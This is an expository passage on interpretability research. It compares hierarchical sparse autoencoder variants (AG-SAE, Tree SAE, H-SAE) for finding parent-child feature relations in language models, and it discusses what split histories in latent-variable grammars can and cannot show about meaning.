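The tests on Gemma checked whether each relation held up on new text, whether the child added anything, and whether a language model judged the relation sensible from descriptions of the latents. For AG-SAE, 70% of relations passed all three checks, compared with 41% of relations found afterwards in an ordinary dictionary and 19% for Tree SAE.

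This seems to conflict with the results of Cao and colleagues, in which Tree SAE did best. The two groups used different language models and different definitions of a good parent, and each group's own design performed best in its tests. The first two of Shen and colleagues' checks resemble the criteria that AG-SAE trains on. The third check is more independent of those criteria, and 77% of AG-SAE's single-parent relations passed it, compared with 23% of Tree SAE's. But a language model made those judgments from written descriptions, which can be plausible and still wrong.

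The determiner tree is evidence against organizing features as a tree. Capitalization separates *this* from *This* in one branch and *the* from *The* in another. These are presumably the same distinction, since both help to mark the beginning of a sentence, but they appear in the tree as two unrelated splits. A dictionary could use a single latent for capitalization and combine it with others. In a graph, a latent for *The* could have two parents, one for definite articles and one for capital letters.

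### What a split history can prove

A split history records which subcategories came from the same earlier one, so researchers can trace descent without a threshold or a probe, whereas they can only estimate it for an ordinary dictionary. Since each node has exactly one subcategory, an ancestor's descendants together cover all of its current cases without overlapping.

The parent and child relation can hold even when the subcategories mean nothing. If the program had split the comma tag and kept both halves, the history would show two children of the comma that behave identically, and pooling them would work perfectly in coarse-to-fine parsing. H-SAE's incoherent children are an actual example of this problem, because their relation to the parent holds by design and doesn't explain anything.

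The order of the splits is also uncertain evidence. Each round divides a subcategory into two, so if a category has three natural parts, two of them must stay together for at least one round. Random noise may help determine which two. Petrov found that grammars from different random starts also differ, so one grammar's history of splits may not be typical.

A direct test would be to retrain the grammar many times and count how often *this* and *that* separate from *the* and *a* in the first round. If they nearly always did, the early split would reflect something stable in the treebank. One could then adapt Zhang and colleagues' control by replacing the siblings in each family with subcategories from other branches of the same tag. If judges who didn't know which families were real found the real ones more coherent, that would be evidence about meaning that the split history alone can't provide.
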